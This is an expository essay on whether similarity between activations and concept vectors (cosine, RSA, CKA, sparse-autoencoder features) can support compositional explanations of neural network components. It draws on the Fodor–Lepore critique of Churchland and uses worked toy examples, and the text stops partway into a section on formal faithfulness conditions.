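# Whether activation similarity can ground compositional explanations of neural network components

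## What is compared, and what an explanation by parts must do

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. Training sets these computations, and no engineer decides beforehand what any one number should stand for. Researchers therefore spend much of their effort labeling parts of a network, for example as a neuron that responds to wheels or a layer that encodes word order. Many labeling methods rely on resemblance. The researcher takes a pattern that goes with a known concept, looks for the part of the network with the most similar pattern, and gives that part the concept's name.

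Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a middle layer of an image classifier that has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a vector for the concept "dog", and she labels the direction "dog". The similarity compares two vectors within one layer and does not involve the weights that lead to the next layer. She therefore cannot conclude from it alone that later units will respond as they would to a dog when the activations move along this direction, though they may well do so.

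### Activations, components and concept vectors

An activation is the number that a unit outputs for one input, or the vector of such numbers that a layer outputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges the activations of D units on N inputs in an N × D matrix. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. A component is any part of the network that an explanation treats as one piece, such as a neuron, an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between words), a layer or a direction. A direction is a fixed set of weights on a layer's units, and its activation for an input is the dot product of those weights with the layer's activation vector.

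A concept vector is a direction that researchers take to represent a concept. To get one for "dog", they can run the network on pictures with and without dogs, then subtract the average activation vector for the pictures without dogs from the average for those with dogs. They can also train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and use its weights as the vector.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow two terms from the philosophy of mind that help distinguish a component from what it is supposed to represent. The *vehicle* is the thing inside the network, and the *content* is the outside condition that the vehicle represents. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both. A similarity method starts from a vehicle and proposes the matched content as what it represents.

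The comparison can take place outside the network's own activation space. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly and pass them through CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in one shared vector space. They average the resulting vectors (thirty patches were enough in their ImageNet experiments) and compute the cosine between that average and CLIP's vector for each candidate label. They give the neuron the label with the highest score, or no label if every score falls below a threshold. A high cosine with "dog" means that the patches that most activate the neuron are, on average, close to the word "dog" in CLIP's space. This describes the neuron's inputs, and is one step further from the network's computation than a cosine between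 two directions in a layer. Dreyer and colleagues use separate relevance scores to estimate how much each neuron contributes to a given prediction.

### Cosine similarity, RSA and CKA

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones, regardless of the vectors' lengths. For example, suppose a layer has only two units, with a direction u = (3, 4) and a dog concept vector v = (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

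Suppose the next layer has two units. The first has weights (1, 1), so it receives the same input from u (3 + 4 = 7) as from v (4 + 3 = 7). The second has weights (4, −3), so it receives 12 − 12 = 0 from u and 16 − 9 = 7 from v. The cosine similarity between u and v is 0.96 whichever unit receives them. A trained network may not contain a unit like the second, but the researcher has to look at the weights, or at their effects, to find out.

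A cosine between two activation vectors requires that both lie in the same space. Two networks do not share a space, and neither do a network and a brain, because their units have no given correspondence. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists set out in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), avoids this problem. Within each system, the researcher measures the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs, then compares the two tables of distances. According to *Representational geometry*, using these tables removes the need for any mapping between units.

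Let layer A have two units, with activations (1, 1) for a picture of a dog, (4, 1) for a wolf and (1, 5) for a car. The ordinary straight-line distances give this table:

| | dog | wolf | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **wolf** | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| **car** | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because each input is at no distance from itself, and the two halves mirror each other, so the table holds only three separate numbers: 3, 4 and 5. Let layer B, in another network, have a single unit with activations 2 for the dog, 1 for the wolf and 5 for the car. Its distances for the same pairs are 1, 3 and 4. The correlation between (3, 4, 5) and (1, 3, 4) is about 0.98, so RSA rates the layers as very similar although one has twice as many units as the other. In general form,

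$$\mathrm{RSA}(A, B) = s_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{v}(D_A), \mathrm{v}(D_B)\big)$$

where D_A and D_B are the two tables, v lists the entries below the diagonal, and s_out is the measure that compares the lists. The researcher chooses both the distance within each system and the outer measure, and the score depends on those choices.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) follows the same plan with a table of similarities in place of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks, and showed that it could find corresponding layers in networks that had started training from different random weights. Let K and L be the two systems' tables of similarities between n inputs, and let H be the matrix that subtracts averages, H = I − (1/n)**11**ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and **1** a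 column of ones. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\;\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

Here tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Apart from a constant factor that cancels, the top of the fraction is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. Researchers mostly use the linear version, in which the similarity of two inputs is simply the dot product of their activation vectors. If X and Y are the two activation matrices with each column's average already subtracted, the formula becomes

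$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F \, \|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where the subscript F marks the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For layers A and B above it comes to about 0.96. CKA is a closer relative of the cosine than it looks: *SOTAlign* (2026) includes a proof that it is exactly the cosine similarity between the two centred tables, once each table is written out as one long vector.

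RSA and CKA each give one number for a pair of whole layers, so they can support attributing matched content to a layer but not to a unit in it. All three measures are also insensitive to some differences between the things they compare, which limits what a high score can establish. For example, rotating a layer's activations does not change its linear CKA score with another layer.

### Carried, used and combined

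A researcher who reports that a component matches "dog" may mean any of three things by it, and they need different evidence.

She may mean that the component *carries* information about dogs: from its activation one can tell, better than by guessing, whether the picture contains a dog. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give this idea an exact form under the name of sensitivity. With s for the concept and r for the response,

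$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s; r)}{H(s)}$$

where H(s) is the uncertainty about s before one sees the response and I(s; r) is the amount by which the response reduces it. If half the pictures contain a dog, the uncertainty is 1 bit; if seeing the activation brings it down to 0.2 bits, the sensitivity is 0.8. A good match is usually evidence for something of this sort, though it can still point to the wrong concept. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how a brain represents the ripeness of apples, with a variety in which the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones do not. A response to colour would then pass for a response to ripeness, until someone ran the test with apples that stay green when ripe. A "dog" direction might be a "fur" direction in the same way.

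She may mean the stronger claim that the network *uses* the information. Pohl and colleagues call this functionality, and their example of its absence is a brain area into which activity merely spills over from a neighbouring area. The spilled activity varies with ripeness, so an experimenter could read ripeness from it, but it plays no part in the decision to eat the apple. Neural networks raise the same problem. According to Dreyer and colleagues, a linear probe, a classifier trained on a layer's activations, shows only that the layer encodes a concept, while TCAV, which tests how sensitive the output is to a concept vector, can also estimate whether the network uses the concept. Klabunde and colleagues add that layers with similar-looking representations can still lead to different outputs.

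Or she may mean that the component can be combined with others, in the sense that it makes the same contribution whichever other components are active. Suppose that raising the dog direction raises the classifier's score for "pet" when the picture shows a sofa, but lowers it when the picture shows snow, which the network has learned to associate with wolves. The direction carries information about dogs, and the network uses it in both settings, but no one could predict from the label "dog" alone whether the score would rise or fall.

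Only this last claim gives a compositional explanation, one that derives the behaviour of the whole network from the roles of its parts and the way they are connected. This is partly because stable roles let a short description cover many states. Twenty components that can each be on or off have 1,048,576 joint states, but twenty stable roles and a wiring diagram cover all of them, including states that nobody has observed. If a component's role changes irregularly with the states of the other components, the researcher needs a separate entry for each combination, and the resulting list records the network's behaviour without explaining it. In philosophical terms, a component with a stable role is a constituent, a part whose content contributes to the content of the whole.

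However, a part can make "the same contribution" in different contexts without producing the same result, as the minus sign does in 7 − 2 and 9 − 5. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) draws a similar distinction among the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a mixture of a few directions from a large stock. Some directions are "value-like". One for Paris, for example, represents much the same information whether the prompt concerns capitals, European cities or tourism. Others are "pointer-like", meaning that their function stays constant but the particular output they promote changes with the context. A pointer-like direction could still be a constituent, but its label would have to name its function, and it is not obvious that searching for the most similar concept would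 find such a label.

### A label for one unit and an explanation of several

The word "compositional" has a second use in this literature. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe single neurons by logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for a neuron in an image classifier. To find a formula, they mark the regions of the test images where the neuron is strongly active and the regions where a candidate formula is true, then divide the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. This ratio, intersection over union, is another similarity measure, and the search keeps the highest-scoring formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) continues the approach with the same score.

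The label is compositional because its formula has parts, but those parts need not correspond to parts of the network. Consider a unit that is active exactly when a picture shows both a floppy ear and a snout. In one network, it receives input from an ear unit and a snout unit, each of which outputs 1 or 0. It doubles both inputs, adds them, subtracts 3, and outputs the result if it is positive. With both present it gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and with only one present it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and outputs 0. In a second network, the corresponding unit receives input from a single "furry face" unit that happens to be active on the same pictures. The label "ear AND snout" fits both units perfectly, but it matches the mechanism only in the first network. Further comparison of the two units' activations on those pictures would not reveal the difference.

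An intervention would distinguish the two networks. To intervene is to change an activation inside a network, let the rest of the computation run, and observe the effect. If we set the ear unit to zero while each network processes a picture of a dog, the ear-and-snout unit stops activating in the first network but not in the second. Setting an activation to zero or some neutral value is called ablation, and pushing activations along a chosen direction is called steering. Williams and colleagues connect such tests with what philosophers of science call a mechanistic explanation, an account of how a phenomenon arises from organised causal interactions among parts. We can use a correct explanation of this kind to predict what would change if we altered a part.

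Similarity scores and intervention results can differ for quite mundane reasons. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which examines sparse autoencoders on small artificial models, matches directions by the absolute value of the cosine, because a direction and its exact opposite match a feature equally well. But the sign matters in an intervention. In one check the matching direction pointed the opposite way from the feature, and steering it the wrong way produced a measured effect of exactly zero. Labels that come from the inputs on which a component is most active carry a subtler risk. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Michael A. (2026) describes such a label as naming an "activation regime", meaning the circumstances in which the component is active, which may differ from what the component causes.

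A single successful intervention supports the claim that the network uses a component in the setting tested. To show that the component can be combined with others, the researcher has to repeat the intervention alongside different components and check the results against a prediction made beforehand from the component's label.

The question is whether content that a researcher assigns by similarity can serve as the content of a constituent, and what that content would have to be like. Philosophers have disputed whether merely similar contents can compose at all, and there are formal definitions of what it takes to explain a network through its parts. Mathematical proofs can establish which facts about a layer a similarity score determines and which it leaves open. Studies that match concepts to units across a dataset provide evidence mainly about what the units carry, while interventions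 in trained networks provide evidence about what those networks use. In networks whose computation is known in advance, a researcher can check a label against the right answer, which she can almost never do elsewhere. Tests that put matched components together in new combinations come closest to checking the prediction about the next layer that the label "dog" seemed to offer.

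## The philosophical argument over whether similar contents compose

The question of whether merely similar contents can combine is older than interpretability research. Paul Churchland, a philosopher who wanted to base the theory of mind on neural networks, debated it around 1990 with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who thought his account of meaning could not work. Their argument from composition contains a mistake as they stated it, but a repaired version holds up and bears directly on the practice of matching concepts to directions.

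### Content as position in a space

On Churchland's view, a network state gets its content from its position in a space of possible states. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, explain the idea with his example of faces. Each dimension of the space stands for a property that affects how alike two faces look, such as nose width, and a face's position along the dimension shows how much of that property it has. Churchland drew the space with three dimensions and guessed that the real one has at least twenty. With the right dimensions, people will judge faces that lie close together to be alike.

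In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) defend the view and point out that it would explain why different people largely agree about which things are similar, and why people recognise a word faster just after a related word. It would also explain why some members of a category seem more typical than others, since they could lie nearer the middle of the category's region. Typicality mattered to Churchland. According to *Brainwork* (1993), a review of his book *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, many of his discussions depend on a "prototype activation model" of how networks represent.

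Appealing to similarity also seemed to avoid an old problem, which is that philosophers have never agreed on what makes two meanings the same. Two people with different beliefs about dogs may not mean exactly the same thing by "dog", which makes it unclear how they communicate. If communication needs only similar meanings, the problem seems to go away.

### The argument from composition

Fodor and Lepore reply that a theory of meaning must explain, among other things, how the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words, and that similarity cannot explain this. They argue that the explanation requires a word to make the same contribution wherever it occurs. "Brown" has to mean the same thing in "brown dog" as in "brown cat". Otherwise someone who understood "brown cat" and "green dog" might not understand "brown dog".

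They state the requirement as a schema, S2: whatever is part of the meaning of an expression is also part of the meaning of any longer expression that contains it. They replace "part of" with "similar to part of" throughout to get S3: whatever is similar to part of the meaning of an expression is also similar to part of the meaning of any longer expression that contains it. They take S3 to be plainly false and conclude that composition needs identical contents.

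In their example, "cat" resembles part of the meaning of "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence's meaning also resembles part of the meaning of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. Yet nothing in the sentence about the explosion resembles "cat" in meaning.

This does not refute S3, because S3 is about an expression and a longer one that contains it, and the sentence about the explosion does not contain the sentence about the leopard. S3 follows from S2. Suppose m is similar to p, and p is part of the meaning of "leopard". By S2, p is also part of the meaning of "the leopard is on the mat", so m is similar to part of the meaning of that sentence, as S3 requires. The example shows only that similarity is not transitive, meaning that a can be similar to b, and b to c, without a being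 similar to c.

Intransitivity is a problem for someone who has given up S2. Someone who consistently replaces identity of content with similarity holds only that something similar to the content of "leopard", call it p′, occurs in the sentence about the mat. She knows that m is similar to p and that p is similar to p′, but it does not follow that m is similar to p′, as she needs it to be. The repaired argument is therefore narrower than the original, because it threatens composition only when what a constituent contributes in one context is merely similar to what it contributes in another.

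The repair separates two uses of similarity that are easy to confuse in interpretability. In the first, a researcher labels a direction "dog" because its cosine with a dog vector is 0.96. Here the concept plays the role of m. The label is slightly inaccurate, but if the direction makes the same contribution in every context, the label is inaccurate by the same amount in each, and the repaired argument does not rule out using it. In the second, the network has one vector for dogs on sofas and another for dogs in snow, with a cosine of 0.96 between them. The constituent then varies with context, so the researcher cannot assume that what she learned about it from dogs on sofas will hold for dogs in snow.

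### How far a chain of similarities can drift

How serious this is depends on how far the contributions can wander. Suppose that a network's dog vector changes a little from sofas to kitchens, again from kitchens to gardens, and again from gardens to snow, and that the cosine similarity across each change is 0.9. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle θ of about 25.8 degrees. If every change turns the vector the same way, the angles add up, and after k changes the cosine with the starting vector is

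$$\cos(k\theta), \qquad \theta = \arccos(0.9) \approx 25.8^\circ$$

In two dimensions the vectors might be (1, 0), (0.90, 0.44), (0.62, 0.78) and (0.22, 0.98). Each has a cosine of about 0.9 with the one before it, but the last has a cosine of only 0.22 with the first.

That is the worst case. In a space with many dimensions, the changes could easily go in unrelated directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and then the cosines multiply instead:

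| Changes of context | Lowest possible cosine with the start | Cosine if the changes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 0.66 |

A researcher who compares only neighbouring contexts may find high similarity every time and still wrongly conclude that the most distant contexts are similar. She can avoid this by comparing every context with one fixed vector. If the dog vector in each context has a cosine of at least 0.9 with the fixed vector, then the dog vectors from any two contexts have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. But this concedes something to Fodor and Lepore, because the fixed vector now serves the purpose that they assigned to identical content. Whether 0.62, or even 0.9, is close enough depends on how much the difference affects the later layers, so the researcher also needs formal bounds on the error.

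In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed vectors that varied in this way. Werning (2002) describes the proposal in *How to Compose Contents*, a review of a book of Fodor's essays. Smolensky represented coffee by a vector over units for small features such as "brown" and "liquid". The vector for a cup with coffee was a sum that included a coffee vector, but this coffee vector could differ from the one in "glass with coffee". Fodor objected that a system could then represent a cup with coffee and a glass with tea without being able to represent a cup with tea and a glass with coffee. Having the coffee vector that goes with cups does not give the system the one that goes with glasses. Smolensky later built a different model, which combines fixed vectors for the parts with vectors for their roles.

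Smolensky's first scheme would have been less vulnerable to the objection if it had included a rule for deriving one coffee vector from the other. A part that changes with its context is still predictable if we can work out the change from the context. The objection is therefore strongest against variation for which nobody has a rule, and knowing that two vectors have a cosine of 0.9 doesn't give us a rule for deriving one from the other.

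### Similar in what respect?

Fodor and Lepore have a second objection that does not depend on S3. Unlike identical things, things that are merely similar are always similar in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. A fake diamond is made to resemble a real one, but people do not value it in the same way. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very much like the same landscape without one. Fodor and Lepore suggest that much of what minds are for is telling such cases apart.

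The same problem affects truth. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is rather like being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Settling for approximate truth does not help, because dogs are similar to cats, but "dogs are cats" is not even roughly true.

The dimensions of a state space determine the respect in which nearby points are similar. If we replaced nose width with the owner's weight in Churchland's face space, closeness in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. Fodor and Lepore ask what makes one choice of dimensions right. One could place apples in a space of colours, since typical apples are red, or place red in a space of fruits, since one typical shade of red is apple red.

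This question can be partly answered for a trained network, because the respects that matter are the ones to which its later weights are sensitive. In the earlier example, two directions had a cosine of 0.96, but one unit in the next layer received input from only one of them, so they differed greatly in the one respect that affects that unit. A cosine weights all the units of a layer equally, which the next layer seldom does. This reply to Fodor and Lepore supports the use of similarity less than it may appear to, because researchers have to look beyond the similarity score to find out which respects matter.

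They also ask what gives the dimensions their content. If a concept's content is its position along dimensions such as redness, then redness cannot get its own content in the same way without a regress. Churchland's answer, as they understand it, is that red things cause activity along the redness dimension. They object that a dog representation could then get its content from being caused by dogs, with no need for a space.

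Werning points out that causal content also has trouble with composition. Suppose that a state represents something only if it responds to it correctly at least 85 percent of the time. If a network's dog unit and its robot unit are each right 90 percent of the time, both meet the threshold. But if their errors are independent, they are both right only 81 percent of the time, so the combined state for robot dogs does not. The accuracy of two components is therefore not enough to determine the content of their combination without knowing how their errors are correlated.

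### Comparing networks of different sizes

Another of Fodor and Lepore's objections led to an experiment. Two people's concepts can be similar in position only if their spaces have the same dimensions, and they argue that people's spaces usually do not. If you know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara, your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that mine lacks. When Fodor and Lepore first raised the problem in 1992, they concluded that a theory of similar meanings still needs an account of when two dimensions mean the same, which is the original question about identity of meaning.

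Laakso and Cottrell answered that one can compare two spaces without matching their dimensions. They correlate the straight-line distances between inputs in one network with those in the other, which is essentially the method that *Representational similarity analysis* set out for neuroscientists ten years later. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space does not change the result.

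They tried the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network had three hidden units, that is, units between the input and the output. To imitate species with different senses, Laakso and Cottrell encoded the samples in four ways:

- twelve decimal numbers for the light measured at different wavelengths
- the same measurements as 96 binary digits
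- the same measurements again, with each spread over five units
- only the sample's number in the list, as three digits.

They trained five networks on each encoding. For networks with the same encoding, the distances between hidden-layer activations correlated above 0.87. Across the first three encodings, the correlations were all above 0.8. They were somewhat lower between those networks and the ones given only list numbers.

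Some of this agreement was already present in the inputs. The decimal and spread-out inputs correlated at nearly 1 before training, so their later agreement shows little about learning. The binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. The list numbers provide the best evidence because they were almost uncorrelated with the other inputs, but even they contained some information about colour, since the list was in colour order. Laakso and Cottrell also report similar representations in a second experiment, in which they varied the number of hidden units.

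Churchland took up the result in 1998. As Fodor and Lepore quote him, he considered it "a decisive answer" to their challenge, because it compares concepts across differences in wiring, sensory input and neural dimensionality. They reply that he has shifted the question from contents to brain states, and that matching brain states across brains of different sizes does not by itself match their contents. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, and a position along one of them is how strongly that neuron fires, whereas the dimensions of a semantic space are properties, and a position along one of them is something the thinker believes.

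They support this with two cases. Suppose my concept of a rock is defined by only three dimensions, from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. Yours has the same position on those three, but you also have dimensions for how animate and how abstract things are, on which you rate rocks as livelier than turtles and at least as abstract as the natural numbers. My space fits inside yours, but it would be odd to say that we have similar concepts of rocks. The second case concerns function. Suppose a certain pattern in a group of neurons makes an animal flee. If the group is placed inside a larger brain with its internal connections intact, the same pattern may have a different effect or none, depending on what the neurons connect to.

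The case of the neurons is more damaging for interpretability, and the toy layers used earlier to illustrate RSA show why. Layer A gave a dog, a wolf and a car the activations (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 5), layer B gave them 2, 1 and 5, and their RSA score was 0.98. After layer A, a single unit can pick out the dog by subtracting both activations from 3 and outputting the result if it is positive, which gives 1 for the dog and 0 for the others. After layer B, no single unit of this kind can pick out the dog, because the dog's activation lies between the other two, and any unit that responds to it will also respond to either the wolf or the car. The two layers have nearly the same geometry, but a unit in the next layer can compute something from layer A that it cannot compute from layer B.

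Laakso and Cottrell partly answered Fodor and Lepore, who had doubted that anyone could say when two spaces contain similar relations, by providing a numerical measure of that similarity. But the measure shows sameness of content only to someone who already accepts that distances in activation space constitute content. Laakso and Cottrell acknowledge that they take this premise from Churchland's theory, so their results cannot also be evidence for it.

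Agreement between networks also varies with the task. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to a wider range of small networks. Networks that classified colours developed consistent structures that matched human colour judgements. But in networks that recognised faces, the relations between categories could vary from one network to another and sometimes seemed to reflect artificial relations instead of intuitive likeness between faces. Colour may be a favourable case because the similarities among colours are much the same whatever the task.

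Recent philosophers who are friendlier to structural resemblance also require more than a match. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such correspondences are too easy to find to fix content on their own. They can fix content only if the system exploits them in a way that explains its success at a task. His example is the rat's place cells, neurons that are each most active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, and several models of route planning suggest that the rat's brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal. Researchers have also found a modest match between a language model's activations for colour words and the arrangement of the colours themselves, but this does not show that the model uses the match. It could be a coincidence,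 or a by-product of some other structure that does explain the model's behaviour.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a similar case against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models grow more alike because they all approach the structure of one reality. They argue that agreement between two models does not settle what either represents, since a state that correlates with dogs also correlates with patterns of reflected light and sometimes occurs in response to a badly lit horse. They suggest asking how later parts of the system use the state. This calls for causal evidence, as does Fodor and Lepore's example of the transplanted neurons.

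### Pet fish

The difficulty takes a more specific form for prototypes. A prototype summarizes what typical members of a category are like, and one psychological theory holds that having a concept consists largely in having its prototype. Fodor and Lepore objected to that theory elsewhere with the example of pet fish. The typical pet is a dog or a cat, and the typical fish might be a trout. The typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. So it seems one cannot work out the prototype of the phrase from the prototypes of its words.

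Some invented numbers show what goes wrong:

| | Lives indoors | Lives in water | Brightly coloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pet** | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Fish** | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Sum of the two** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Pet fish** | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Adding the prototypes works well for the first two columns but misses the bright colours, which neither pets nor fish in general have. Bright colours most distinguish pet fish from other fish. The cosine between the sum and the true prototype is still 0.94, so someone who judged the combination by cosine alone would think it had succeeded.

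Defenders of prototypes have replied by proposing better ways of combining them. In a model that the psychologists Edward Smith, Daniel Osherson and colleagues published in 1988, a prototype is a list of attributes, such as colour and shape, each with a weight and a range of usual values. In "red apple", the word "red" sets the colour attribute to red and increases its weight, leaving the rest of the apple prototype unchanged. This suits adjectives that affect a single attribute. It is less clear how "pet" should change the prototype for "fish", since pets differ from other animals in many ways.

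James Hampton, another psychologist, proposed that a combined concept inherits attributes from both of its parts, loses those that conflict, and gains others from people's knowledge of the things themselves. On this account, people think of pet fish as brightly coloured because they have seen aquariums. Fodor and Lepore's side can object that this gives up composition, because the colours come from neither word. A defender can reply that the words need not supply everything, but that composition does have to explain how someone who had never seen an aquarium could still work out that a pet fish lives in water in somebody's house. This reply is reasonable for people, who can learn about goldfish separately. A researcher who wants to predict a network's behaviour from its parts has a harder task, because her prediction will leave out whatever the network has learned separately about the combination.

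Werning reports a related example of Fodor's that does not depend as much on special knowledge. A good example of red hair is usually not a good example of red, since red hair is red only by the standards of hair. A person or classifier could therefore be excellent at recognising both red things and hair but poor at recognising red hair. The model with attributes and values can handle this if "red" selects the reddest colours that hair normally has, but this requires a rule that takes account of the noun, which the positions of "red" and "hair" in a space do not contain.

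This matters for concept vectors because the simplest kind is an average. If a researcher gets a "pet" vector by averaging a layer's activations over pictures of pets, mostly cats and dogs, her vector summarises typical pets, much as a prototype does. If she subtracts the average for other pictures, the vector becomes the difference between two such summaries. A goldfish may then score low on her "pet" direction even if the network correctly treats goldfish as pets in later layers. Training a classifier may reduce the problem, since a classifier can give no weight to features that typical pets merely happen to share, such as fur, but only if the training pictures include enough pets without them.

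### Holism and sparse features

Language models have reopened the dispute, because they represent meaning in roughly Churchland's way and these representations are plainly useful. The models rest on the distributional hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) illustrates the hypothesis with a toy table of how often three words occur near "paws", "bark" and "wing". The counts are (50, 77, 3) for "dog", (48, 4, 2) for "cat" and (0, 10, 47) for "bird". The cosine similarity is about 0.61 between "dog" and "cat", and about 0.06 between "cat" and "bird".

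Such a model is holistic, in that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. The standard objection is that holistic meanings are unstable, because if one word changes, so do all the words related to it, and no two speakers will ever mean the same thing. Grindrod and colleagues reply by distinguishing absolute change, in which the vectors move, from differential change, in which they move relative to one another. If the collection of texts in the toy example doubled in size and the proportions stayed the same, every vector would double in length, but no word would become relatively closer to any other. They argue that only differential change could threaten communication. They then built two small language models from growing collections of text, and found that words used more often and more consistently had more stable relations to other words.

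Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, applies the idea to Fodor and Lepore's problem of differing dimensions. Two spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. This resembles Laakso and Cottrell's answer, but uses neighbours instead of distances, and it has the same limits. It measures how far two models treat "lion" alike, but doesn't explain how either gets from "toy" and "lion" to the meaning of "toy lion".

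Sparse autoencoders suggest a way to do that. Many of the directions, or features, they find seem to have an intelligible meaning. Perhaps the meaning of "king" is made up of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". In a sentence about a child's toy lion, the network might remove "ferocious" and "large" from its vector for "lion" and add "cuddly". Meanings would then be built from parts after all, and closeness in the space would be a side effect of sharing parts.

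Grindrod argues that a sparse autoencoder's ability to reproduce activations by adding up features doesn't prove that the features are parts of what the activations mean. He compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be duplicates, and one could rebuild a great many words from them, but a column of ink is no part of what a word means. Similarly, rebuilding the activation vectors shows that the features are parts of the vehicle that carries the content, but it takes further evidence to show that the content divides in the same places.

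The features give him more reason for doubt. In a sample from the language model Gemma 2, he found features for salt, roofing materials and aviation regulations, which look more like topics than building blocks of word meaning. He chose the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* as a favourable case. One feature for forms of "grow" seemed to account for most of its representation, and a feature for "-ing" endings also contributed. The largest autoencoders he discusses have up to 34 million features, far more than the number of words to be decomposed.

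The training method also works against basic parts, because it rewards using few features at once. A small autoencoder might learn "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green", and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one has room for separate features for "blue square", "red circle" and the other four combinations, so it needs only one feature for a blue square. Similarly, a feature for women's names may come to exclude "Lily" if "Lily" has a feature of its own. Newer designs partly counteract this by forcing some features to stay general, but Grindrod finds no clear sign yet that they recover basic meanings. He concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, at the same level. His samples of a few dozen labels, most of them written by language models, can cast doubt on the alternative but can hardly rule it out.

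Sparse features change Fodor and Lepore's argument in one respect. In a given autoencoder, a feature adds the same direction every time it is active, and only the amount varies. Its cosine similarity with itself across contexts is exactly 1, so it cannot drift as Smolensky's coffee vectors did. But the direction is defined over neurons, so Fodor and Lepore's distinction between neural and semantic dimensions still applies. The same direction can have different effects in different contexts, depending on what else is active and what later layers do with it.

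## Formal conditions for explaining a network through its parts

A direction's effect depends on the layers after it, so an explanation built from sparse features, or from any other parts, must also describe what those layers do. To judge whether the explanation's steps agree with the network's, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose comparing intermediate values. They hold that an explanation should be detailed enough to write out as pseudocode and run alongside the network. At each layer i, the explanation gives values s_i and the network has activations x_i. The explanation is *explanatorily faithful* over a set of data to the extent that s_i closely matches x_i at every layer. This is stricter than *behavioural* faithfulness, which only requires the final outputs to agree.

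A similarity measure can score how close the match is, so this criterion seems to give activation similarity a place in explanations by parts. However, even a perfect match on the data does not guarantee that the explanation describes the parts correctly.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose an image classifier has one unit whose output, a, is 1 when the animal in a picture has a bill, and another whose output, b, is 1 when the animal has feathers. A component in the next layer copies a and ignores b. A researcher's pictures show only ducks, geese, cats and dogs, so a and b are always equal on them, and she labels the component "a AND b".

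| Bill (a) | Feathers (b) | Occurs in the pictures? | Component's output | Value of "a AND b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 |

The label "a AND b" matches the component on every picture in the dataset, but so do "a", "b" and "a OR b", because a and b always occur together. Of the sixteen possible functions of a and b, these four match the component on the two combinations that occur, both features present and both absent. If three features always occurred together, 64 of the 256 possible functions would agree with the data. No similarity measure can choose among these functions, because their outputs on the data are identical.

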